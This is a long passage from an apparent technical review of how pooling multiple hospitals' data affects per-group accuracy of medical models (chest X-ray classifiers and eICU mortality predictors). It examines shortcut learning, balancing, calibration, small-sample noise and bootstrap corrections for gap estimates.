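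It has a second possible cause. Adding a hospital where pneumonia is rare lowers the average prevalence, so even a network that cannot recognize hospitals will predict pneumonia less often. With equal batches from MIMIC and NIH, the average prevalence is 4.07%. If an X-ray shows shadows that are 20 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, the network would estimate a 59% chance of pneumonia after training on MIMIC alone but 46% after training on both. With a 50% cutoff, it would now miss sick patients at both hospitals, though a lower cutoff would recover many of them. The shortcut explanation requires results at the two hospitals to diverge, and the 37 cases are better evidence of that than the regression.

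Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from NIH, where 1.2% showed pneumonia, and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. Ranking patients only by their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on the NIH patients. A network trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays reached 0.802 on Mount Sinai patients, and one trained only on NIH X-rays reached 0.750 on NIH patients. The pooled AUC was high largely because the network could tell the hospitals apart.

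Zech and colleagues then built training cohorts with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how they split the pneumonia cases between the hospitals. Making pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other improved results on pooled test data but not on X-rays from a third hospital system in Indiana. The Indiana data include only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to reliably detect a small gain or loss.

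The mammography study from the previous section fits the same account. All its outside images were abnormal, so a model that used an image's source to predict its label would tend to miss suspicious images from the home screening program. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* reports that a simple classifier could tell the three collections apart almost perfectly. With one fixed cutoff, adding the outside images to the training set reduced the share of suspicious home images that the model detected from 66% to 53–55%, while its accuracy on normal images hardly changed. The test set had only about 30 suspicious exams, so the drop amounts to roughly four exams.

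### Why cardiomegaly gained and pneumonia lost

Cardiomegaly and pneumonia both differ in prevalence by a factor of five to seven between MIMIC and NIH, but adding a second hospital's data had nearly opposite effects on worst-group accuracy for the two diseases. It improved accuracy almost every time for cardiomegaly, but led to few improvements and many large losses for pneumonia.

Compton and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the diagnosis matters. Median worst-group accuracy was 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia. An enlarged heart is fairly easy to see in an X-ray, so a network has less to gain from identifying the hospital. The Bayes calculation supports this. If a visible sign is 200 times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, the probability of disease is 94% at one hospital's pneumonia prevalence and 73% at the other's. Both are well above the cutoff, so the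 hospital changes the decision only when the image is more ambiguous.

This explanation is plausible but based on only two diseases. Compton and colleagues mention that hospitals may label the same disease differently, which could matter more for pneumonia. Cardiomegaly was only relatively easy, since a median worst-group accuracy of 36% means the networks got most cases in that group wrong.

### Balancing the hospitals

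If the clue comes from unequal prevalence, a developer can remove it by making the prevalences equal. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy patients from the hospital where the disease was rarer. Matching NIH's 1.31% pneumonia prevalence to MIMIC's 6.82% would require discarding about 91,000 of NIH's 113,000 images, and matching PadChest to CheXpert for pneumothorax would require discarding about 97% of PadChest.

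| Second hospital | Comparisons | Worse than one hospital, unbalanced | Worse than one hospital, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 27 | 16 | 6 |
| PadChest | 27 | 12 | 4 |
| CheXpert | 27 | 10 | 8 |
| MIMIC | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 47 | 21 |

Balancing helped in 45 of the 47 comparisons where simple pooling had done harm, but the balanced network beat the single-hospital network in only 33 of the 47 and did worse in the other 14. Across all comparisons, 21 balanced networks did worse than their single-hospital counterparts, so the remaining seven must come from pairs where simple pooling had helped.

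Where pooling had already helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy, compared with simple pooling, in 26 of 61 comparisons. Loss of data explains much of this. When Compton and colleagues held the training sets at the same size, balancing did worse than not balancing in only 16% of all comparisons. Loss of data might also explain why balancing did so little when CheXpert was the second hospital. CheXpert has the highest prevalence of four of the seven diseases, so balancing for those diseases discards images from the first hospital.

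For a given disease, balancing helped most when the two hospitals' prevalences were furthest apart. The hospital is then the strongest clue to the diagnosis, but balancing also discards the most data. Some of the benefit may have come from the effect Chaudhuri and colleagues describe, in which discarding cases from a large class moves the decision boundary away from the small class.

Balancing can also fail for a reason unrelated to data size. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that removing the correlation between hospital and disease is not always enough, because an image feature can depend on both. Suppose pneumonia raises lung brightness by 2 units and hospital B's scanner also raises it by 2, while hospital A's scanner adds nothing.

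| | Without pneumonia | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0 | 2 |
| Hospital B | 2 | 4 |

If we balance the data so that 10% of patients at each hospital have pneumonia, the hospital alone gives no information about the disease. But a brightness of 2 could mean a sick patient at A or a healthy one at B, and healthy patients at B are nine times as common. A network that uses only the brightness will classify all of them as healthy and miss every sick patient at A. The harm in this case comes from recognizing the hospital too poorly, because a network that could identify it perfectly could subtract the scanner's effect and classify every patient correctly.

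Compton and colleagues offer limited support, from one disease out of seven. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and the hospital could be identified from the atelectasis networks' representations 93% of the time, compared with 99% for the other networks. As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose training on balanced data with an added penalty so that, given the network's representation of the image, the hospital gives no further information about the disease. In the table, no such representation can come from brightness alone, so the network would need some other sign of pneumonia.

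Kina and Petersen (2026) propose a more recent method that discards nothing. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, they argue that standard training adjusts a network's probabilities to the prevalence in each group, so the probabilities should be readjusted to one common prevalence. In the pneumonia example, converting the 25% for the NIH image from a prevalence of 1.31% to the average of 4.07% gives 51%, and the network detects the patient again. The method requires knowing the group at the time of the prediction, which is a problem for many traits but not for hospitals.

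They tested the method on pneumothorax, where the shortcut was a chest drain, a treatment that many patients with the disease already have. The AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on images that went against the shortcut and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on images that fitted it. The fall matters little, since the network had been detecting the treatment. The test set had only 100 images, and it is an open question whether the method works as well when the shortcut is the hospital.

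### The noise in the smallest groups

PadChest has about 100,000 images, of which 0.31% show pneumothorax, so a 10% test set has about 31 positive images, compared with about 1,800 for CheXpert. At a true accuracy of 30%, the standard error for 31 images is 8.2 points. Testing both networks on the same images cancels part of the noise, but even if their predictions differ on only four of the 31, the standard error of the difference is still about 6 points. Some of the images may also show the same patient. Averaging over three seeds reduces the noise from training, but Compton and colleagues used the same test split for every seed, so the average still depends on the same 31 images.

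This group appears in 6 of the 108 comparisons, three with PadChest as the first hospital and three with it as the second. Without those six, worst-group accuracy would have fallen in 41 to 47 of the remaining 102 comparisons (40% to 46%), so the main result still holds.

Three more groups are small. Pneumonia at NIH and edema and consolidation at PadChest each have between 123 and 156 positive test images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points at a true accuracy of 30%. Each group appears in six more comparisons, bringing the number that involve small groups to 24. If all 24 had shown a fall, removing them would lower the share of comparisons with a fall to 27%. If none had, removing them would raise it to 56%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much a count of falls can depend on a few small groups.

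The count includes every fall, however small, and chance alone would produce a fall about half the time if adding a hospital never changed anything. So 43% is not in itself evidence of harm. The evidence for harm comes from the large losses for pneumonia, the shifts between shortcut and leftover groups, and the recovery after balancing. The pneumonia results are not fully independent, because half of them use the same 148 or so positive images from NIH. But the typical group of sick patients has several hundred to several thousand test images, and noise in groups of that size is too small to explain a large loss.

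### Brain scans and tissue images

*Bias in Machine Learning Models Can Be Significantly Mitigated by Careful Training* (Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos, 2022) reports a more hopeful result for brain scans. The study pooled scans from several clinical studies to detect Alzheimer's disease (1,596 people), schizophrenia (1,019) and autism (669). A basic neural network's AUC differed clearly by sex and age. A carefully tuned ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, had no statistically significant differences by sex, age, race or clinical study. For Alzheimer's disease, the gap between women and men in the share of patients detected fell from 16 percentage points to 4.

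Wang and colleagues' best ensemble used "multi-source" data, by which they mean different kinds of information about the same people, such as genetic data and cognitive test scores, not data pooled from several hospitals. Adding this information raised the overall AUC for Alzheimer's disease from 0.935 to 0.968 and significantly improved the AUCs for both sexes, but the gap measures did not differ significantly between the ensembles with and without it. The gaps narrowed mainly because the data were better prepared, for instance by filling in missing values instead of dropping them. Every model trained on several clinical studies, so the results cannot show the effect of adding another.

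These results also don't show that the gaps vanished. The Alzheimer's data included about 24 Asian people, or roughly five in each of the five test sets. Wang and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01, which makes it easier to find no bias. For schizophrenia, the best ensemble's differences between clinical studies had a p-value of 0.022, so they did not count as significant, but their effect size (Cohen's *f*) was 0.86, and 0.4 is conventionally considered large.

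Work on pooling has since moved toward changing how models are trained. Roy, Enam and colleagues (2026), in *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D. to handle Data Distribution Shifts*, studied segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels in a structure such as a cell nucleus or a tumor. They trained on one collection of breast-cancer tissue images, added increasing amounts of a second, and tested only on the first. They did the same with ultrasound images. With ordinary training, the overlap between the marked and true regions fell as they added more of the second collection.

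The proposed remedy is a training penalty that pushes the network's representation of the structures in one collection away from its representation of the background in the other, and vice versa, so that "structure" and "background" mean the same thing in both. With this penalty, performance on the first collection improved overall as images from the second were added. The experiment covers one pair of tissue collections and one pair of ultrasound collections, all small.

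The theoretical justification is weaker than the result. Standard theory assumes that images are independent draws from one distribution, while Roy and colleagues assume only that they are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Exchangeable images may depend on one another, as successive batches from one clinic do. But each image must still follow the same distribution, and Roy and colleagues measured clear differences in pixel brightness between their two tissue collections. The penalty may work because it makes the network's representations more alike across collections, whether or not the images are exchangeable.

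They also report gains for the "worst-off samples", which are the images with the lowest scores, not a group of patients. These tests used single collections without pooling, and the best-scoring images often gained more than the worst. On one ultrasound collection, the worst images gained 1.6 points and the best gained 4.4, so the gap between them widened.

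## Adding hospitals to intensive-care models tested on 400 patients

Most patient groups in the X-ray study had hundreds of test images, but a group in a single hospital's intensive-care records may have fewer than ten test patients. In 2024, Shen and colleagues ran their main experiments on records from the 12 eICU hospitals described earlier, using 1,500 patients from each hospital for training and 400 for testing. The models used data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die.

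They compared logistic regression, LightGBM (a form of gradient boosting) and an LSTM, a neural network that reads measurements in the order they were taken. Each result is an average over 25 models, from five-fold cross-validation repeated five times. The main results required more than 28,000 models.

They judged overall performance by AUC, which here measures how well a model ranks patients who died above those who survived. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, but its precision depends mainly on the number of deaths. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) reports 6,253 deaths in 113,382 eICU stays for this task, or 5.5%. At that rate, a test set of 400 patients would include about 22 deaths. A test set of the same size from hospital 73, where 1.9% of patients died, would include about eight. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.05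 with 22 deaths, and an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.10 with eight deaths. Comparing two models on the same patients cancels some of this noise, and averaging over random splits removes more.

Training on one hospital and testing on another usually lowered AUC. Replacing a hospital's own training records with hospital 199's lowered AUC by 0.04 at hospital 338 but raised it by 0.06 at hospital 73. Outside records could well help at hospital 73, because its own 1,500 training records would include only about 29 deaths, compared with 75 to 150 at a hospital with a death rate of 5–10%. But with about eight deaths in its test set, a gain of 0.06 could also be due to chance.

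Adding outside records to a hospital's own also gave mixed results. Adding hospital 443's records raised AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Shen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.47 between the change in AUC from adding another hospital's records and the change from training on those records alone, and suggest that the second could help predict the first. But both changes subtract the same baseline, the AUC of a model trained only on the hospital's own records. If that baseline is too low by chance, both changes look too good. Even if the three AUCs were unrelated and equally noisy, the shared baseline would produce a correlation of 0.5.

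### Choosing hospitals by similarity

A hospital would like to know which outside records to request before paying for them, so Shen and colleagues looked for a similarity measure that needs only a small sample. They trained a logistic classifier to predict whether a patient's record came from the outside hospital or the target hospital. Their similarity score is the average probability of "outside hospital" that the classifier assigns to the outside hospital's patients. The score is about 0.5 if the hospitals are indistinguishable and close to 1 if they are easy to tell apart, so a high score means low similarity.

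The higher the score, the more AUC tended to drop when a model trained at one hospital made predictions at the other. The correlation was −0.30, so the score accounts for about 9% of the variation between pairs. The p-value of about 0.0005 assumes the pairs are independent, but they all involve the same 12 hospitals. Including the outcomes with the other data barely changed the correlation. Differences between hospitals in age, sex, race or death rates did not correlate significantly with the drop.

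The score is cheap to compute. Scores from 100 patients had a correlation of 0.97 with scores from 2,000.

Shen and colleagues then used the score to add three hospitals at a time, 4,500 records in all, for two target hospitals. The table shows the AUC of logistic regression at hospital 199.

| Training records | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Its own 1,500 | 0.842 |
| Plus the three nearest hospitals (300, 458, 167) | 0.855 |
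| Plus a mixture from all the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three farthest hospitals (73, 252, 443) | 0.826 |

The paper attributes both 0.855 and 0.826 to the "worst three" hospitals, but the preceding sentence makes clear that 0.855 belongs to the nearest three. This order matches the score's prediction, and the nearest three also did best at hospital 443. However, the whole range at hospital 199 is 0.029, less than the standard error of a single AUC with 22 deaths. With the LSTM, adding even the three farthest hospitals slightly improved AUC at hospital 443.

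The score may also measure something other than similarity to the target. Hospitals 300, 458 and 167 were the nearest to both targets, even though the targets' patients differ greatly: 53% are Black at hospital 443, and 96% are White at hospital 199. Hospitals 73 and 252 were among the farthest from both. Hospital 73 has few deaths, so its records might be a poor addition anywhere. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022), an earlier study of eICU, found that models trained at hospital 73 lost a median of 0.087 in AUC when tested at other hospitals.

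*Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning* (Sun, Zhang and Watkins, 2025) proposes a score that compares how two hospitals' records relate to outcomes. The score comes from training a model at each hospital, testing it at the other, and averaging the extra errors. Sun and colleagues paired the eICU hospital with the highest death rate with each of ten others. Simply combining the two hospitals' records lowered the error in nine of the ten pairs. The average reduction was 5.9% for the six hospitals that the score rated as promising and 3.0% for the four that it rated as uncertain. These figures average the errors at both hospitals in a pair, so they don't isolate the benefit to the target hospital. They also balanced the numbers of deaths and survivors and did not report results by group, so the test doesn't show how combining records affects small groups when deaths are rare.

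### Group accuracy at hospitals 443 and 199

For groups defined by race, adding the three nearest hospitals had opposite effects at the two targets. The last row of the table is the sum of the two rows above it.

| | Hospital 443, own records | Hospital 443, plus nearest three | Hospital 199, own records | Hospital 199, plus nearest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.583 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
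| Accuracy gap | 0.329 | 0.050 | 0.198 | 0.448 |
| Implied accuracy of the best group | 0.912 | 0.883 | 0.948 | 0.948 |

Shen and colleagues say that the result at hospital 199 is likely due to small sample sizes, and the same caution applies to the improvement at hospital 443. They don't give the size of any group, so the next table uses patient counts from Tan and colleagues to estimate the average number of patients from each of these hospitals, and from four others discussed below, in a random test set of 400.

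| Hospital | White | Black | "Other" | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 443 | 173 | 210 | 13 | 2 |
| 199 | 385 | 7 | 8 | under 1 |
| 458 | 251 | 122 | 21 | 6 |
| 420 | 343 | 18 | 32 | 6 |
| 338 | 372 | 6 | 21 | 1 |
| 167 | 285 | 29 | 80 | 6 |

Neither study reports the following inference from these counts. At hospital 443, the worst-group accuracies of 0.583 and 0.833 equal 7/12 and 10/12. Among groups of up to 100 patients, only those whose size is a multiple of 12 can score 0.583, and the "Other" group would have about 13 patients. The 25-point rise may therefore come from three more patients being classified correctly. If three predictions change and each is equally likely to become right or wrong, all three change in the same direction one time in four. The exact 95% interval is 28% to 85% for seven right out of 12, and 52% to 98% for ten.

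The best group at hospital 443 also lost 2.9 points, which accounts for about a tenth of the narrowing of the gap. When Shen and colleagues added a mixture of data from all the other hospitals instead of the nearest three, the gap widened to 0.414. That would happen if the model got six of the 12 patients right instead of seven while the best group stayed at about 0.914. If so, the model trained with the mixture got one fewer patient right than the original model and four fewer than the model trained with data from the nearest three.

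At hospital 199, the fall in worst-group accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500 could come from one more wrong prediction in a group of four patients, or two more in a group of eight. The best group is probably the White patients, since 365 right out of 385 gives 0.948. Its accuracy did not change, so those one or two patients would account for the entire 25-point increase in the gap. The starting gap of 0.198 is also unremarkable for groups this small, since the earlier calculation for this hospital gave an expected gap of 15 points among three groups with identical true accuracy.

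Shen and colleagues describe their results as averages over repeated runs, which is an objection to this reading. An average over 25 runs on the same 12 patients could be any multiple of 1/300, and only one in 25 of those is a whole number of twelfths. The reported figures match twelfths, so they look like results from a single test set on which the runs agreed. If the test patients did vary between runs, the match is a coincidence and averaging would have removed some of the noise, but every run would still draw on the same 83 "Other" patients at hospital 443.

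### Adding 1,000 records to 1,000

In 2026, Tan and colleagues used the same hospitals and types of model to study the effects on each group. They trained a baseline model on 1,000 records from the target hospital and tested it on 400 patients. They then added 1,000 records from another hospital. As a control, they instead added 1,000 more from the target hospital, which shows how much a larger training set helps when the population stays the same. In a separate experiment, they added only one group's patients from the other hospital.

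At hospital 458, with logistic regression, adding any hospital's records raised accuracy overall, for White patients and for Black patients, but lowered it for the "Other" group in nearly every case. These declines are much weaker evidence of harm than the same number of independent declines would be, because they are all measured against the same baseline model and the test set would have only about 21 "Other" patients. If the baseline model got one or two of those patients right by luck, nearly every comparison would show a decline of 5 to 10 points.

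At hospital 420, accuracy for Black and "Other" patients sometimes fell sharply, even when the added records came from hospital 420 itself. More data from the same population should rarely make a model worse, so much of this fall is probably chance. Adding the hospital's own records, the control, generally raised accuracy but was typically not the best of the 12 choices. This is not evidence that outside records are better, because if all 12 choices were equally good, the control would come first only one time in 12.

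Some other striking results also come from tiny groups. With the LSTM, adding outside records greatly improved accuracy for Black patients at hospitals 338 and 199, which would have six or seven Black test patients each. At hospital 167, every addition raised overall AUC and lowered AUC for Black patients. The test set there would include about 29 Black patients, of whom one or two died. With a single death, the group's AUC is the share of survivors whom the model ranks below the patient who died. Tan and colleagues left the AUC blank when a group had no deaths.

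They also tested three rules for choosing a hospital to help a particular group: the one where the group makes up the largest share of patients, the one with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients from the group are most similar by the score above. With logistic regression and LightGBM, none of these rules was reliably related to the change in the group's accuracy. With the LSTM, all three were reliably related to it, but only for Black patients. Tan and colleagues conclude that the rules are unreliable.

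It is harder to conclude that the rules don't work at all, because noise in a group's measured accuracy would hide a weak relationship, and half of the 12 hospitals would have 13 or fewer "Other" test patients. White patients allow a better test of the rules, since every hospital's test set has at least 173 of them, but their accuracy typically changed by less than a point.

The check on MIMIC-IV adds little evidence. The design requires 1,000 training and 400 test patients, but there are only 746 urgent admissions. The appendix lists 22 Black patients added from this source, which has only 17. The counts for all five groups match their shares of the source multiplied by 1,000, so either the study drew some patients more than once or the counts are not the actual numbers of patients used. If it did draw patients more than once, some test patients may also have been in the training data.

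The appendix table that compares each group's change in share with its change in accuracy also seems to be misaligned. The rows for Asian patients contain the accuracy changes that another table gives for Black patients, the rows for Black patients contain those for Hispanic patients, and so on. When each group is paired with its own accuracy changes, the correlations are 0.81 for Asian, −0.25 for Black, −0.06 for Hispanic, −0.46 for "Other" and 0.53 for White patients, each from nine data points. Only the correlation for Asian patients would be significant, and it comes from changes of less than a point in a group with 12 patients among the urgent admissions.

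### Mean discrepancy

After rejecting these rules, Tan and colleagues propose a criterion based on death rates. A group's mean discrepancy is the absolute difference between the share of its patients the model predicts will die and the share who die. They found that groups with a larger discrepancy had lower accuracy, and that when adding a source reduced a group's discrepancy, its accuracy tended to rise. They conclude that a developer should add the source that reduces the discrepancy most.

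Part of this relationship is arithmetic. A false alarm raises the predicted share of deaths and a missed death lowers it, so in a group of *n* patients

mean discrepancy = |false alarms − missed deaths| / *n*

1 − accuracy = (false alarms + missed deaths) / *n*

Tan and colleagues show that the discrepancy can never exceed 1 − accuracy. It equals 1 − accuracy when all the errors are of one kind. The table shows four invented models for a group of 100 patients, six of whom die.

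| Model's predictions | False alarms | Missed deaths | Accuracy | Mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody survives | 0 | 6 | 94% | 6 points |
| Six deaths, three of them correct | 3 | 3 | 94% | 0 points |
| Six deaths, none correct | 6 | 6 | 88% | 0 points |
| Twenty deaths, five of them correct | 15 | 1 | 84% | 14 points |

The model that gets every death wrong has a discrepancy of zero, so a low discrepancy allows high accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. A high discrepancy does rule out high accuracy, because the two can't add up to more than 1 for any model or data. This limit is the straight edge in the paper's plot.

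Noise can also create the correlation between changes in discrepancy and changes in accuracy. In a group of 13 patients where false alarms already outnumber missed deaths, one more false alarm raises the discrepancy and lowers accuracy by 7.7 points each. The plot's caption reports strong correlations only for the minority groups, where a single patient affects these measures most, although the text claims the trend for all groups.

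The criterion is also hard to use. It requires the outcomes of the group's test patients and a model trained on each candidate source, so the developer must already have the data from every source. A developer with both can calculate the group's accuracy directly. Choosing a source by its test-set results also makes that source look better than it is. Separate validation patients would avoid this, but a small group has few to spare.

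A developer may still find it useful to compare each group's death rate in the added records with its rate at the target hospital before buying any data. If the rate is much higher in the added records, a model trained on them may predict too many deaths for that group. Shen and colleagues found no significant link between differences in death rates and the loss of AUC, but AUC does not depend on a cutoff, so accuracy at a fixed cutoff could still suffer.

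### Calibration after adding data

A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% die. Tan and colleagues calibrated their models with isotonic regression, which uses outcomes among held-out patients to adjust each predicted risk without reversing the order of any two patients. They used 200 held-out patients from the same mixture of hospitals as the training set. At a death rate of 5.5%, about 11 of those patients would have died.

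The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst source that they could have added.

| Group | Source added | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Best | +2.3 ± 0.3 | +2.8 ± 0.1 |
| | Median | +0.7 ± 0.9 | +2.2 ± 0.1 |
| | Worst | −3.4 ± 2.7 | +1.2 ± 0.4 |
| Black | Best | +4.2 ± 1.6 | +3.4 ± 0.9 |
| | Median | +0.6 ± 2.6 | +1.5 ± 1.1 |
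| | Worst | −4.1 ± 2.8 | −5.9 ± 4.3 |
| "Other" | Best | +6.1 ± 2.2 | +8.7 ± 1.3 |
| | Median | +1.2 ± 3.2 | +0.1 ± 1.7 |
| | Worst | −3.4 ± 2.8 | −13.0 ± 4.4 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that adding data and then calibrating gives, on average, the highest best-case results and better worst-case results. The table supports this for White patients. For Black patients, calibration slightly lowered the best case and made the worst case worse. For the "Other" group, it raised the best case, but the worst-case loss grew from 3.4 to 13.0 points. Calibrating on mostly White patients can suit them and still be wrong for a small group.

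They also conclude that choosing a good source matters more than calibration, because the best source without calibration beat the worst source with it in the great majority of cases. This comparison favors the choice of source by design. Even if neither the source nor calibration had any effect, the highest of a dozen noisy results would beat the lowest of another dozen almost every time. A fair comparison would use the same source with and without calibration. For the median source, calibration added 1.5 points for White patients and 0.9 for Black patients, and subtracted 1.1 for the "Other" group. Only the gain for White patients is larger than the spreads.

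Some of the gain for White patients may come from the model predicting fewer deaths. A calibrated model gives a patient a risk above 50% only if most similar patients die, which is uncommon in these data. If the cutoff is near 50%, calibration pushes the model toward predicting survival for nearly everyone, whichever source the developer added. That would explain why the best, median and worst sources are within 1.6 points of each other for White patients.

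Later work suggests that adjusting cutoffs narrows gaps between groups more than calibration does. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built synthetic patient records for 16 conditions and compared two ways of adjusting a trained model. They measured how much groups differed in the share of sick patients flagged and in the share of healthy patients flagged, and took the larger difference as the gap. A separate cutoff for each group narrowed this gap in all 48 runs, while separate calibration for each group narrowed it in only 19. On real intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, *A Controlled Study of Fairness Interventions for Temporal Graph Transformers* reports that separate cutoffs, applied after calibration, cut the gap in the share of deaths detected from 20–23 percentage points to under 3. Calibration alone left the AUC gaps about the same or made them worse, as expected, because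 it hardly changes how a model ranks patients.

### Accuracy when few patients die

If a model predicts survival for everybody, its accuracy in each group equals that group's survival rate, so the group results could reflect death rates more than the quality of the predictions. In a sample of 5,000 eICU patients, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports 206 deaths among 3,811 White patients, 28 among 568 Black patients, 10 among 210 Hispanic patients and 19 among 354 others. Predicting survival for everybody would be right for 94.6% to 95.2% of patients, depending on the group, a gap of 0.6 points. In MIMIC, the gap would be 6.2 points, because *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) reports intensive-care death rates of 14.6% for Asian, 12.1% for White, 9.7% for Black and 8.4% for Hispanic patients.

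Neither differences in death rates nor an unlucky draw of deaths can therefore explain gaps of 20 to 45 points at hospitals 443 and 199. If 5.5% of patients die, the chance of five or more deaths among 12 patients is less than one in 3,000, so a model that gets only seven of 12 right is probably predicting deaths that don't occur. In the large groups, though, accuracy may be little more than the survival rate. The best group at hospital 199, its 385 White patients, had an accuracy of 0.948. A model that predicted survival for all of them would score the same if 20 died, a death rate of 5.2%. That would also explain why the accuracy stayed the same after the training set quadrupled.

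Accuracy is also a poor measure for a hospital that wants warning of deaths. In the table of invented models, the model that identifies five of six deaths has the lowest accuracy, 10 points below the one that predicts survival for everybody. A rise in worst-group accuracy after adding data could mean that the model recognizes more deaths, or that it has stopped predicting deaths in that group.

The share of deaths that a model misses is closer to what matters, but its sample size is only the number of deaths. A random test set from hospital 443 would include, on average, 0.7 deaths in the "Other" group. Singh and colleagues used this measure on the ten largest eICU hospitals in their data, with 1,631 patients from each. They combined Black, Hispanic and Asian patients into one group and compared it with everyone else. Across pairs of training and test hospitals, the share of missed deaths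 differed between the two groups by a median of 9 points, and the direction varied. Hospital 338 stood out, but its minority group had only 74 patients, which would mean about four deaths at a rate of 5.5%.

When Singh and colleagues pooled hospitals into four US regions and used 5,000 patients from each, AUC varied much less. The median gap in missed deaths fell from 9 points to 4, and they concluded that pooling does not remove it. If the 9-point gap were entirely noise, the larger test sets alone would shrink it by a factor of about 1.75, to about 5 points. For a model trained in the Midwest and tested in the West, the estimated gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to 17.4.

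## Correcting gap estimates and testing for real differences

An interval from −7.7 to 17.4 points doesn't show which group has more missed deaths. More test patients would narrow it. A hospital with one trained model and one test set can also use its existing patients to subtract the differences that chance alone would produce and to test whether one group's score is lower than chance would explain.

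### Subtracting the noise

Lum and colleagues correct the variance across groups, because it is the measure whose upward bias they could write as a formula. Suppose there are *K* groups. Each measured accuracy *Y_k* is the true accuracy *μ_k* plus an independent error with mean zero and variance *σ_k*², the squared standard error. The variance starts from the sum of squared distances from the average measured accuracy *Ȳ*:

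Σ(*Y_k* − *Ȳ*)² = Σ*Y_k*² − *K* · *Ȳ*²

On average, noise adds *σ_k*² to each *Y_k*² and Σ*σ_k*²/*K*² to *Ȳ*². The whole sum is therefore too large by Σ*σ_k*² − Σ*σ_k*²/*K*, which equals Σ*σ_k*² · (*K* − 1)/*K*. The variance divides the sum by *K* − 1, so the excess is Σ*σ_k*²/*K*, the average squared standard error. Subtracting it gives

corrected variance = measured variance − average estimated squared standard error

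Statisticians have used this correction since 1954, and it later became popular for measuring how much results differ between studies. Lum and colleagues estimate each squared standard error as *Y_k*(1 − *Y_k*)/*n_k*, where *n_k* is the group's number of test cases. They set negative variance estimates to zero, because a variance can't be negative.

The three groups at hospital 199 have 385, 8 and 7 test patients. With a true accuracy of 90% in each group, noise produces an average variance of 0.0081. The estimated correction averages 0.0070, so it removes 87% of this excess. Dividing by *n_k* − 1 instead of *n_k* would remove all of it on average, before any negative results are set to zero.

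The correction can still be far off for a single test set. If the model gets 347 of 385, 8 of 8 and 5 of 7 patients right, the measured variance is 0.0211, a standard deviation of 14.5 points. The correction reduces the variance to 0.0113 and the standard deviation to 10.6 points, although the true value of both is zero. A hospital therefore also needs an interval around the corrected estimate.

### Why the bootstrap counts the noise twice

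The usual way to get an interval is the bootstrap. The analyst draws *n_k* cases with replacement from each group's *n_k* test cases, then recalculates the variance across groups. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

This fails because each resample contains two rounds of noise. The measured accuracy already differs from the true accuracy by chance, and the resampled accuracy then differs from the measured one by chance. Adding the two rounds gives

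variance of a resampled accuracy = 2*μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n* − *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n*²

The last term appears because the variance computed from a measured accuracy tends to be slightly smaller than the variance computed from the true accuracy. Unless the group is tiny, the total is almost double the original noise.

In one of Lum and colleagues' simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance across groups is zero and each squared standard error is 0.0032. The variance across groups in a resample averages about 0.0063. The single correction removes about 0.0031 and leaves 0.0033, which would mean that the groups' true accuracies had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. The bootstrap intervals surround this wrong value and exclude zero.

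The double correction subtracts both rounds of sampling noise. For each resample, the analyst puts each group's resampled accuracy into the formula above, averages the results over the groups, and subtracts that average from the resample's variance. In the same example, this leaves about 0.0003.

Lum and colleagues checked how often 95% intervals contained the true variance, using 1,000 simulated datasets for each of four scenarios. Each scenario had about 5,000 people in 100 groups, with either 50 people in each group or between 10 and 90. True accuracy was either 80% in every group or spread evenly across groups from 10% to 90%.

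| Group sizes | True accuracy | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups had the same true accuracy, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true gap of zero. The double-corrected intervals contained it more than 95% of the time, perhaps because an interval that cannot go below zero can miss zero only by being too high.

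These simulations have far more groups than a typical hospital study, and no group has fewer than 10 people. The method also can't correct for noise in a group with a perfect score. If the model gets all eight patients in a group right, every resample of that group is also eight out of eight, so the bootstrap estimates no noise in its accuracy and subtracts nothing. At hospital 199, this would happen to the group of eight in 43% of test sets.

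### Gaps in the Adult income data

Lum and colleagues then applied the double correction to the Adult data, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 70% of the records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tested them on the rest. The model was right for 87.3% of the test set, which included about 130 people in the category "American Indian and Eskimo" and about 15 people over 85.

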